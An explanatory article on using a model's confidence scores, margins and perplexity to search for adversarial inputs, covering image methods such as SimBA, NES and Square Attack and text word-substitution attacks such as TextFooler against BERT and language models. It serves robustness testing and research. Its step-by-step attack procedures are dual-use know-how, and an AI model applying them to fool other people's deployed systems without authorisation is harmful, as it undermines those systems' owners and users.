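# Using a model's own confidence to search for inputs that make it fail

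## What is a black-box search for failures, and what counts as confidence?

A black-box search for failures tests a machine-learning model without seeing its weights or training data. The tester sends the model an input, reads the response, changes the input and tries again, looking for a small change that shouldn't affect the right answer but makes the model's answer wrong. Researchers call the resulting input an adversarial example. Most of the literature describes the search as an attack, though developers also use it to measure the robustness of their own models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates an effective method to 2013, when two groups independently found adversarial examples by using the model's gradient, which shows how the output responds to a slight change in each part of the input. Only someone who has the model itself can compute that gradient directly, so everyone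 else has to work from queries, each of which is one input sent and one response read back.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for testing language models, includes an example with a sentiment classifier, which labels the tone of a text as positive or negative. The classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

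### The task

The search starts from an input x that the model answers correctly, with right class y. The model gives each class k a score fₖ(x), and its answer is the class with the highest score. The tester looks for an altered input x′ on which some class other than y scores highest. x′ must belong to the edit set, which contains the altered inputs that the test allows. Any wrong answer counts as a failure, but some studies set the harder, targeted task of producing one particular wrong answer, so they need more queries.

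For images, the edit set is usually defined by a limit on the size of the change. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) requires the distance between x′ and x to stay within a bound ε. Under one common measure of distance, written ℓ∞, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Text has no such natural measure of distance. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space for a text as all results of valid transformations of the original that also satisfy a set of linguistic constraints. Swapping a word for a synonym is one such transformation. The constraints can require the new word to be the same part of speech, and the two sentences to have a minimum similarity as measured by a second model.

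These rules are used because nobody checks during the search whether the right answer has stayed the same. "Spotless" is close enough in meaning to replace "perfect", but a synonym list also includes words that are not close enough, and the search cannot distinguish between them.

The search also needs a query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per starting input. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) allows its text search, which also uses gradients, 200 queries per input during training and 2,000 during evaluation. If the search ends without finding a wrong answer, it counts as unsuccessful on that input. The success rate is the share of inputs the model initially answered correctly for which the search finds a failure within budget. An unsuccessful search shows only that this procedure found no failures within this budget, and the edit set may still contain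 some.

### What the tester can read

Access varies between models. NIST separates score-based searches, in which the tester sees confidence scores or logits, from decision-based ones, in which only the final label comes back. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add a level between the two, where the model returns scores for a few top classes only. Language models add another, where the response is free text. For the actor sentence the levels look like this:

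| What comes back | Response to "Perfect performance by the actor" | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| All class scores | positive 0.99, negative 0.01 | How strongly the model favours the right answer, and how close the nearest rival is |
| A few top scores | positive 0.99 | The same, as long as the classes that matter stay on the list |
| Label only | positive | Whether the answer is right |
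| Text only | "The tone is positive." | The answer, and any confidence that the model states on request |

When a classifier has two classes whose probabilities sum to one, the top score determines the other. In an image classifier with thousands of classes, the top score reveals less about the rest, and the scores may not be probabilities. When Ilyas and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, it returned a "confidence score" for a varying number of top classes, and the scores did not sum to one. Google Photos attached labels with no scores.

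The same paper reports how its methods performed as they were given less information. They were tested on the harder, targeted task against InceptionV3, a classifier for the ImageNet photo collection. With all class scores, the search succeeded on 99.2% of images at a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6% at a median of 49,624 queries. With the top label alone, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample at about 2.7 million queries. In that last case, the researchers estimated a score by adding random noise to the image many times and checking how often the classifier still returned the target label, so each estimate took many queries. These figures are for one family of methods in 2018. NIST now says recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

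Papers define "black-box" differently. NIST uses the term for any tester who can query a model but has no inside knowledge of it, whether or not the model returns scores. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) call access to probabilities "grey-box" and use "black-box" only when the model returns nothing but its output. They consider black-box access normal for someone testing a commercial language model.

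### The confidence signals

A confidence score is any number that the model gives, or can be made to give, for how strongly it favours an answer. The term covers several different quantities.

A **logit** is the raw number that a neural network produces for a class, before any conversion to a probability. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which turns the logit zₖ of class k into

exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

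The result is the **class probability**. Logits of 4.6 for positive and 0 for negative give a probability of 0.99 for positive. This conversion compresses the top of the scale. If an edit cuts the gap between the two logits from 9.2 to 8.2, the probability falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9997, so a tester with access to the logits can see the change much more clearly than one who has only the probabilities. A high probability also doesn't mean that the model has good grounds for its answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

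The **margin** is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. When it is negative, the model is wrong. The search by Andriushchenko and colleagues tries to lower the margin. With two classes, the margin carries the same information as the probability of the right class, but with three the two can rank edits differently. Suppose a classifier gives a positive review 0.45 for positive, 0.30 for neutral and 0.25 for negative. One edit changes these scores to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another changes them to 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17. A tester who watches only the probability of the right class prefers the first edit, although the second brings the model closer to an error, with a margin of 0.01 instead of 0.10.

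Language models that write text work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the logarithm of the probability of a given token is its **token log-probability**. To score a whole answer, the tester can combine the log-probabilities of its tokens into a **perplexity**. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines this as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, writes the same quantity as a root of the inverse probability. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

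perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives the three tokens of a correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the answer's perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.36, or about 1.41. If an edit to the question cuts the second probability to 0.4, the product falls to 0.18 and the perplexity rises to about 1.77. Perplexity is 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1, so a tester searching for failures looks for edits that raise the perplexity of the correct answer.

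Perplexity is an average per token, so a change in one token's probability affects it less in a longer text. Halving one probability out of three multiplies the perplexity by about 1.26, while halving one out of thirty multiplies it by about 1.02. Perplexity also has no fixed threshold like the margin's zero, so a value of 1.77 does not show whether another answer has become more likely, and the tester still has to read what the model writes. It suits models that generate text from left to right, but Hugging Face notes that it is not well defined for models such as BERT, which learn by filling in masked words.

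Perplexity serves as a confidence signal when it is computed on the model's answer. Papers on text searches also use it for a second purpose. Formento and colleagues, for example, report the perplexity of the edited input as a rough check on whether it still reads like ordinary language, so the tester wants this value to be low.

**Verbalised confidence** is confidence that the model states in words or numbers when asked, such as "61%". It can be obtained from a model that returns only text. The statement is itself generated text, though, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports findings that such statements tend to be overconfident and may reflect how people write about certainty more than the model's actual uncertainty. Formento and colleagues had models choose among five levels, from "Highest" to "Lowest", and combined several guesses and their levels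 into one score.

### Two meanings of "random search"

In random perturbation, the tester creates each altered input by drawing independently from the edit set. If the model's answer isn't wrong, the tester starts over with a new draw. The tester doesn't use any confidence scores the model returns.

An accept-or-reject search also proposes changes at random, but it compares each new score with the best one so far. If the score has moved towards failure, the search keeps the change and builds the next proposal on it. Otherwise it discards the change. Andriushchenko and colleagues call their method of this type "random search", a name that goes back to work by Rastrigin in 1963, and a footnote distinguishes it from random sampling inside the allowed region. Good results for "random search" in this sense are therefore not evidence for blind sampling.

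A film review from Formento and colleagues shows the difference. It called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and the language model under test labelled it positive, with a score of 0.13 for negative. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised that score to 0.33. The label was still positive, so a tester who drew edits blindly would have thrown the sentence away. The search kept it, replaced "look" with "heed", and the score reached 0.78 and the label turned negative. (Whether "a blithely serious heed at young women" still means what the reviewer meant is open to doubt.)

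### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary of how far a model departs from this is the **expected calibration error**, or ECE. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

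ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 100 reviews. On 50 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 40 right, an accuracy of 0.8. On the other 50 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 30 right, an accuracy of 0.6. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel write it as P(S > E), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen error. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. If two correct answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.6, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

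Papers also compute AUROC with other groups. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the general definition, which is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. For a sentiment classifier, the groups could be positive and negative reviews. AUROC would then measure how well the score separates the two, which doesn't directly show whether the classifier is less confident when it is wrong.

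A model can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. The film-review classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested had an average confidence of 74% on the reviews it got wrong, which is far too high, yet its AUROC was a respectable 82%. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), GPT-4's verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than the other models', but its average AUROC was only 62.7%.

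Both measures pool many inputs, and Guo and colleagues define calibration as a probability over the whole distribution of inputs and labels. A search does something else: it compares edited versions of one input. Imagine a classifier that reports 0.8 for every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its calibration is perfect and its ECE is zero, but every edit returns 0.8 until the label flips, so the search has nothing to follow. Now take a two-class model and halve all its logits. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and the ECE changes, yet any edit that lowered the old score also lowers the new one, and the search makes the same choices as before. (Scaling does get in the way at the extremes, as Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found.)

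Formento and colleagues expect a search that lowers stated confidence to make errors more likely, because of the low ECE and high AUROC. That is a reasonable guess, but these metrics don't establish it, because they were measured on ordinary, unedited test inputs. The search depends on how the score changes after an edit, such as replacing "look" with "heed".

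## How does a confidence score steer changes to an image?

The simplest image search is an accept-or-reject search that uses the margin as its score. It proposes a change to the current image, queries the model, and keeps the change only if it lowers the margin. The search ends when the margin drops below zero or the query budget runs out.

Four numbers are enough to follow the loop by hand. Suppose an image has four values, the search may raise or lower each by one unit or leave it alone, and the changes δ₁ to δ₄ affect the margin like this:

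margin = 0.95 + 0.6δ₁ − 0.3δ₂ + 0.2δ₃ + 0.1δ₄

The tester doesn't know this formula and sees only the margin. The scores are logits, so the margin can exceed 1. The search goes through the values in order, tries +1 on each, and tries −1 if +1 didn't help.

| Query | Change tried | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ₁ = +1 | 1.55 | discard |
| 2 | δ₁ = −1 | 0.35 | keep |
| 3 | δ₂ = +1 | 0.05 | keep |
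| 4 | δ₃ = +1 | 0.25 | discard |
| 5 | δ₃ = −1 | −0.15 | keep: the model is now wrong |

The search finds a failure in five queries without ever changing the fourth value. In a different order it can take seven queries, and the average over all orders is six.

A tester using random perturbation would set each of the four values to +1 or −1 at random and check the answer. Only two of the 16 possible patterns give a negative margin: (−1, +1, −1, −1), at −0.25, and (−1, +1, −1, +1), at −0.05. Each draw has a one in eight chance of success, so the tester needs eight draws on average. The saving is small here because the example has only four values. A photograph has more than a hundred thousand, and random noise almost never moves enough of them the right way at once.

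The example is easier than a real image because its margin is a plain sum, so a change that helps by itself still helps after other changes. This may not be true of a neural network, and much of the work on image searches has gone into choosing changes that are likely to help.

### Testing one direction at a time

The procedure in the table is a small version of SimBA, a method that Guo, Gardner and colleagues introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). SimBA tracks the probability of the right class instead of the margin. Each round goes as follows:

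1. Pick at random a direction that the search has not used before.
2. Add a step of size s in that direction and query the model. If the probability of the right class falls, keep the step.
3. If it doesn't fall, subtract the step from the image instead, query again, and keep this change if the probability falls.
4. If neither helps, leave the image as it was.

The search makes the second query only when the first one fails, so a round costs 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

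A direction here is a pattern of change to the image. The simplest version changes one colour value of one pixel. Another version uses smooth wave patterns that cover the whole image, starting with the broadest. In tests of random directions on ResNet-50, a standard classifier for ImageNet photos, adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the probability of the right class for 98% of the waves but only 73% of the single colour values.

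The directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the steps cannot cancel out. After T kept steps of size s, the image is a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of s√T from the original. With s = 0.2, the setting in the paper, 400 kept steps give a distance of 4. Halving s allows four times as many kept steps within the same distance, but requires more queries.

The wave patterns need fewer queries on most images, with a median of 582 against 944 for single values, but they leave out some changes that the search may need. On the harder, targeted task, the wave version still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the single-value version succeeded on all of them.

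SimBA also works with incomplete scores, such as those from Google Cloud Vision. Guo, Gardner and colleagues tried to push an image's three original top labels out of the top of the list by lowering whichever of the three had the highest score. This succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, while a search using only labels succeeded on 25%. After one of these searches, the service labelled a photo of camera equipment "Weapon" and "Gun", both at 94%.

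### Estimating the gradient from score differences

A tester who knew the gradient could change every value in the right direction at once. Score differences can approximate it. To measure how the margin F responds to the i-th value of the image, the tester raises that value by a tiny amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and calculates

[F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a change of one unit in the i-th value alone. This is a central difference. In the four-value example, eight queries reveal all the weights and a ninth confirms the failure. That is slower than the five-query search, which was already changing the image while it measured.

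Estimating the gradient this way takes too many queries to be practical for a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At two queries per value, one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and the search needs a new gradient after every step.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) measures the gradient for a few values at a time instead of all of them. Its search picks 128 values at random, queries the model twice for each, updates those 128 and picks again. To reduce the number of values for ImageNet photos, it searches over a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, then enlarges the pattern to the size of the photo. This succeeded on 88.9% of 150 photos against the Inception-v3 classifier. Each search could run for up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries.

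In ZOO, Chen and colleagues also avoid the softmax function's compression of high probabilities by computing the margin from the logarithms of the probabilities. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so the tester can recover the logit margin if the model returns enough digits.

The coarse pattern doesn't always contain a failure. At 32 by 32, the search found none for one photo of a bagel, which the model recognised with 97.0% confidence. The researchers then set a harder task on the same photo, making the model answer "grand piano", which had an initial probability of 0.0006%. They refined the pattern in stages, to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, and concentrated on the regions that had changed most. The search first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the stages, it didn't succeed within 20,000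 rounds.

Ilyas and colleagues reduced the cost by measuring along random patterns that cover the whole image. Their estimator, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws a pattern u, queries the model at x + σu and x − σu for a small σ, and weights u by the difference between the two scores. With n patterns, the estimate of the gradient is

g = (1 / 2σn) Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

Even one pattern can give a useful direction. In the four-value example, take u = (1, 1, −1, 1). Moving along u raises the margin by 0.2 per unit, so the estimate of the weights is (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2). Two of its four signs are wrong, since the true weights are (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Still, a step in the opposite direction, (−1, −1, +1, −1), lowers the margin from 0.95 to 0.75. Averaging over more patterns reduces the error in the estimate, because the errors differ between independent patterns.

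On ImageNet, the researchers used 50 queries for each gradient estimate. The search then moved every value of the image by a small fixed amount, using only the signs of the estimate to choose the direction, and clipped the result to stay within the allowed change. The targeted task took a median of 11,550 queries, or about 231 steps. One full central-difference gradient for the same 299-by-299 images would take 536,406 queries, nearly 50 times as many.

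NES estimates the gradient from scratch at each step. Bandits, a follow-up by Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, describes Bandits as using prior knowledge that the gradient usually changes little between steps and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. When Wang ran both methods against ResNet-50, with at most 10,000 queries per image, Bandits succeeded on 96.6% of images with an average of 854 queries, and NES succeeded on 91.3% with an average of 1,335.

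Guo, Gardner and colleagues compared both methods with SimBA on 1,000 photos, also against ResNet-50 and counting any wrong answer as a success:

| Method | Average queries | Average size of change (ℓ2) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA, single values | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA, wave patterns | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

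SimBA found more failures with smaller changes and fewer queries, although it never estimates a gradient. Query counts are comparable only within a study. NES averaged 28,174 queries in this one and 1,335 in Wang's test of the same type of network, which capped queries at 10,000 per image.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps several candidate images at once. In each generation it queries the model with every candidate, drops the ones with the highest margins, and produces new candidates by combining and randomly altering the rest.

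Suppose the search keeps two candidates in the four-value example, (−1, +1, +1, +1) with a margin of 0.35 and (+1, +1, −1, −1) with a margin of 0.95. Joining the first half of the first candidate to the second half of the second gives (−1, +1, −1, −1), which has a margin of −0.25, so the model fails. Joining the other two halves gives (+1, +1, +1, +1), with a margin of 1.55. Each score is for a whole candidate and doesn't show how much each half contributes, so the search has to query the model on both combinations.

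This kind of search can work from a ranking of candidates, so it doesn't need a reliable estimate of the score's slope, or gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues that exposed failures in models whose defences add randomness or round off the input, both of which interfere with gradient estimates. They also discuss a search by Meunier, Atif and Teytaud that uses covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and reshapes it around the ones that scored well. This search divides the image into fixed squares and changes each square as a unit, which reduces the number of values it has to choose.

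### Square Attack

Square Attack returns to a single image and the simple loop of keeping or discarding. When no value may change by more than ε, it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by ε at random. Query the model and record the margin.
2. Set the size of the next square. The first squares cover about 5% of the image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 rounds. On a 224-by-224 image, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.
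3. Place the square at a random position. For each colour, choose up or down at random, and set every value in the square to ε above or ε below the original.
4. Clip any value that falls outside the valid range for an image, and query the model.
5. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the square. Otherwise restore what was there before.
6. Stop if the margin is below zero or the budget has run out. If not, return to step 2.

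The search keeps nearly every pixel value at the edge of its allowed range, so it uses almost the full permitted change from the first query. It can also correct an earlier square by overwriting it with a later one, whereas SimBA's later steps can't undo its earlier ones.

A second version works under a limit on the total ℓ2 distance. Because the limit applies to the whole image, the search removes the change in one square so that it can change another square more.

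The square shape suits convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. A patch has the strongest possible effect on a filter's output when it covers the filter completely. A 6-by-6 square changes 36 pixels and completely covers a 3-by-3 filter at 16 positions. A 3-by-12 rectangle changes the same number of pixels but covers the filter at only 10 positions, and 36 scattered pixels may not cover it at any.

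Using one sign per colour has a similar rationale. If neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, the effects of changing them add up when they all change in the same direction, but mostly cancel when their signs are independent. For a uniform block of h by h pixels, the effect on the margin grows with h² when the pixels share a sign and with h when their signs are independent. On a 50-by-50 square, sharing a sign makes the effect roughly fifty times larger.

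Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on 1,000 ImageNet photos with ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every version used the same rule for keeping or discarding a change, and all succeeded on every photo.

| What the search proposes | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, independent signs | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
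| Squares, independent signs | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangles, one sign per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Squares, one sign per colour | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Squares, one sign per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

The average query count falls from 401 to 73 while the score and the acceptance rule stay the same. The search can use the score only to choose among the changes it proposes, so the way it draws those changes, called the proposal distribution, also matters. Weak results may therefore come from poor proposals rather than an uninformative score. The gain depends on the model, though, because the argument for squares is based on convolutional filters. Andriushchenko and colleagues found similar query counts on three networks whose filters have gaps between their weights, but these networks were still convolutional.

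The researchers proved that a simplified search with independent signs converges, meaning that on a smooth function it eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. Such a point need not be an input that makes the model fail. The proof doesn't cover the fastest version, which uses squares with one sign per colour and halved the number of queries in practice.

*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) improves SimBA by estimating which parts of the image matter, using a second model that the tester has, and proposing changes there more often. A further version alternates queries to the target model with gradient steps computed on the second model, which makes the search less likely to get stuck.

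The comparison with other methods used 1,000 ImageNet photos and a budget of 10,000 queries, though the figures for CMA come from the paper by Meunier, Atif and Teytaud. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries in successful searches:

| Limit on the change | Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per value (ℓ∞), 0.05 | Bandits | 96.6%, 957 | 98.6%, 727 | 98.0%, 394 |
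| | CMA | 99.2%, 630 | 100%, 270 | 99.9%, 219 |
| | SignHunter | 99.0%, 471 | 99.9%, 129 | 99.7%, 95 |
| | Square Attack | 99.7%, 197 | 100%, 73 | 100%, 31 |
| Total distance (ℓ2), 5 | Bandits | 90.2%, 1,486 | 93.2%, 939 | 89.8%, 511 |
| | SimBA, wave patterns | 64.5%, 651 | 87.3%, 582 | 92.1%, 452 |
| | Square Attack | 92.9%, 1,100 | 99.3%, 616 | 99.2%, 377 |

SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, estimates only the signs of the gradient, by changing whole blocks of the image and then smaller ones. Under the per-value limit, its average number of queries is the closest to Square Attack's, but still 1.8 to 3 times as high.

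Two of SimBA's average query counts under the distance limit are lower than Square Attack's, but these averages leave out unsuccessful searches, so a method that fails on difficult images appears to need fewer queries. On the images where Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries against ResNet-50 and SimBA averaged 563. SimBA's success rate is also lower than in its own paper because it makes no further progress once its steps have used up the fixed distance limit.

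On VGG-16 under the per-value limit, Square Attack's successful searches take a median of one query. At least half of them therefore succeeded with the initial stripes alone, before the model had returned any score that could steer a change. The low median is evidence that the stripes are well chosen, but it doesn't measure how much following the confidence score helps.

Wang later repeated the per-value test and got nearly the same averages for Square Attack: 217, 78 and 31 queries. Placing several squares at once made the search slower. With 16 squares per round, the average against ResNet-50 rose from 78 to 194 queries, probably because the score reflects only the squares' combined effect, so a harmful square can cancel a useful one.

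Square Attack isn't always the most successful method. On the targeted task under the distance limit, it succeeded on 66.5% of images against Inception-v3, compared with 75.5% for Bandits and 74.5% for SimBA. The targeted tests also showed a weakness in using the margin as the objective. When the goal is one particular answer among a thousand, the strongest competing class can change from round to round, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that later changes to the image then undo the progress made by earlier ones. They got better results by maximising the model's confidence in the target class, which depends on the scores of all the classes.

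### When the gradient is misleading

Some models look robust because their gradients are uninformative. Near the original image, the score may be flat, or so uneven that the local slope doesn't lead toward a failure, even though failures exist a little further away. Researchers call this gradient masking. It misleads testers who have the model and follow its true gradient, as well as those who estimate the gradient from small score differences.

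Square Attack is less exposed to the problem because it doesn't measure a slope. It compares the scores of two complete images, and each proposal is large enough to get past a small flat or uneven patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits whose training had included adversarial examples. They report robust accuracy, the share of test images on which the model is still right after the search, so a lower figure means that the search found more failures. For changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 2:

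| Method | What it uses | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 100 starts | the model's true gradient | 59.8% |
| Bandits | estimated gradient | 80.1% |
| SimBA | one small step at a time | 87.6% |
| SignHunter | estimated signs of the gradient | 95.9% |
| Square Attack | large changes, kept or discarded | 16.7% |

A tester who used only SignHunter would have concluded that the model withstands nearly all changes of this size. SimBA also keeps or discards whole changes, and it did badly too, so avoiding gradients is not enough. The larger proposals probably account for much of the difference.

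Square Attack has also shown that one defence was less robust than claimed. The defence, post-averaging, averages a model's output over random points around the input. Its developers tested it on ImageNet with projected gradient descent and measured a robust accuracy of 76.1%. Square Attack reduced this to 0.4%.

These tests can use far more queries than the ImageNet averages. The researchers ran Square Attack on the digit classifier from the table above and on a second robust one, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each value. They used 50 random starts of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. The attack left the second classifier with a robust accuracy of 92.58%, lower than the 93.33% left by the best earlier attack, which had full access to the model. On the first classifier, it was slightly less effective than the best full-access attack, leaving 88.25% compared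 with 88.13%.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The loop has changed little since the results of 2017 to 2020. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still sorts score-based methods into gradient estimation and random search, with NES and Square Attack among its examples. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still uses the margin as the objective. SimBA is still used for comparison, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it a strong baseline.

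*DP-TRAE* (2025), a method for protecting the privacy of images, follows SimBA's rule but changes neighbouring pixels together in blocks. It needs fewer queries as a result, for much the same reason that Square Attack does with its squares.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) moves the search into a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The paper adapts six existing score-based methods to change the generator's internal representation of an image instead of its pixels. In a small test of this approach on artificial data, a search using NES with eight queries per step made the classifier fail in only 10% of runs. The score pushed each sample towards an error, but every noise-removal step pulled it back towards the original class.

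Other work tries to defend against score-based searches by making the score less useful to the tester. Examples include *Random Logit Scaling*, *Dashed Line Defense* and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). The last of these describes score-based searches as generally stronger than label-only ones and harder to defend against.

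## How do confidence and perplexity steer changes to text?

A search can't change a word by a small amount the way it can change a pixel value. It either replaces "look" with "heed" or leaves it alone, so the tester has no small step from which to estimate a slope. A text search therefore has to choose which words to edit and what to replace them with, and reject edits that change the text's meaning.

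Trying every combination of word substitutions is infeasible. If each of W words has T possible substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 edited texts, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰ for 20 words with ten synonyms each. Limiting the search to texts with exactly five edited words still leaves about 1.55 billion. Confidence scores make the search manageable by letting it build up a failure one word at a time.

### Ranking the words first

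Most text searches begin by finding out which words the model relies on. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced as a baseline for testing classifiers. It works like this:

1. Query the model with the original text, then once more for each word with that word deleted. The resulting drop in confidence is the word's importance.
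2. Sort the words by importance and remove function words such as "the" and "when".
3. Take the most important word left. Look up its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. Drop any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, as measured by a second model.
4. Query the model with each remaining substitute. If any of them makes the answer wrong, stop. If several do, choose the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original.
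5. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers confidence the most, if any lowers it, and return to step 3 with the next word.

Writing f for the score of the right class and x∖w for the text without word w, the importance of w is

I(w) = f(x) − f(x∖w).

If deleting a word changes the model's answer to another class, TextFooler adds the rise in that class's score. The deletion puts the word near the top of the list but doesn't count as a failure, because the edit set contains only synonym swaps.

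Suppose a classifier labels "a charming and funny film" positive with a confidence of 0.96. Without "charming" the confidence is 0.71, without "funny" 0.83 and without "film" 0.95, so the search starts with "charming". It tries "delightful" (0.94), "pleasant" (0.80) and "quaint" (0.62), and keeps "quaint". For "funny" it tries "amusing" (0.55) and "comical" (0.41). There are only two classes, so a confidence of 0.41 in positive means the label is now negative. The search used 11 queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and five for the synonyms.

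The ranking saves many more queries on a longer text. For 20 words with ten synonyms each, a search that edits five words needs at most

1 + 20 + 5 × 10 = 71 queries.

A greedy search without the ranking tries every synonym of every unedited word in each round, then keeps the best single edit. It has 20 words to try in the first round, 19 in the second and so on, so five edits take

1 + 10 × (20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16) = 901 queries.

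For a 40-word text with ten edits, the total is 141 with ranking and 3,551 without it. Doubling the length roughly doubles the first total and almost quadruples the second.

Jin and colleagues measured similar growth in queries when they attacked a BERT model they had adapted for classification. Their method, TextFooler, used an average of 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. On the short reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words. When the researchers chose the same share of words at random instead of by ranking, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

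Deleting a word shows how much the model relies on it, but not whether a synonym would have a similar effect. An important word may have no usable substitutes. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), by Ren and colleagues, accounts for this. It replaces each word with a placeholder for an unknown word and records the change in score, then multiplies that change by the largest gain from any of the word's synonyms. It has to try every synonym of every word, so in the 20-word example it uses 221 queries before it makes its first edit.

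Both methods also measure each word's effect while the rest of the text is intact. If "charming" and "funny" are each enough for the model to classify a review as positive, deleting either one barely lowers its confidence, so both words rank low even though replacing both would change the answer. Extremely overconfident models cause a similar problem because the drops become too small to rank reliably. Raina and colleagues found that TextFooler and PWWS expose fewer failures in such models.

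### Keeping several candidates

Beam search reduces the risk of committing to the wrong edit early. In each round it tries every available substitution in every text it holds, then keeps the b best results, where b is the beam width. The greedy search that needed 901 queries is a beam search with b = 1.

If a model labels a text correctly with a confidence of 0.90, and edit A lowers this to 0.70 while edit B lowers it to 0.75, a greedy search keeps only A. It may then miss the failure if the best continuation from A reaches only 0.60, while B followed by a third edit, C, reaches 0.45. A beam search of width two keeps both A and B, and finds the failure. A beam search of width b needs roughly b times as many queries as a greedy search in every round after the first.

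A genetic search applies the evolutionary method used on images to a population of edited texts, often 60 of them. In each generation, it replaces a random word in each text with the best available substitute. It then mixes the words of pairs of texts, choosing texts with better scores more often.

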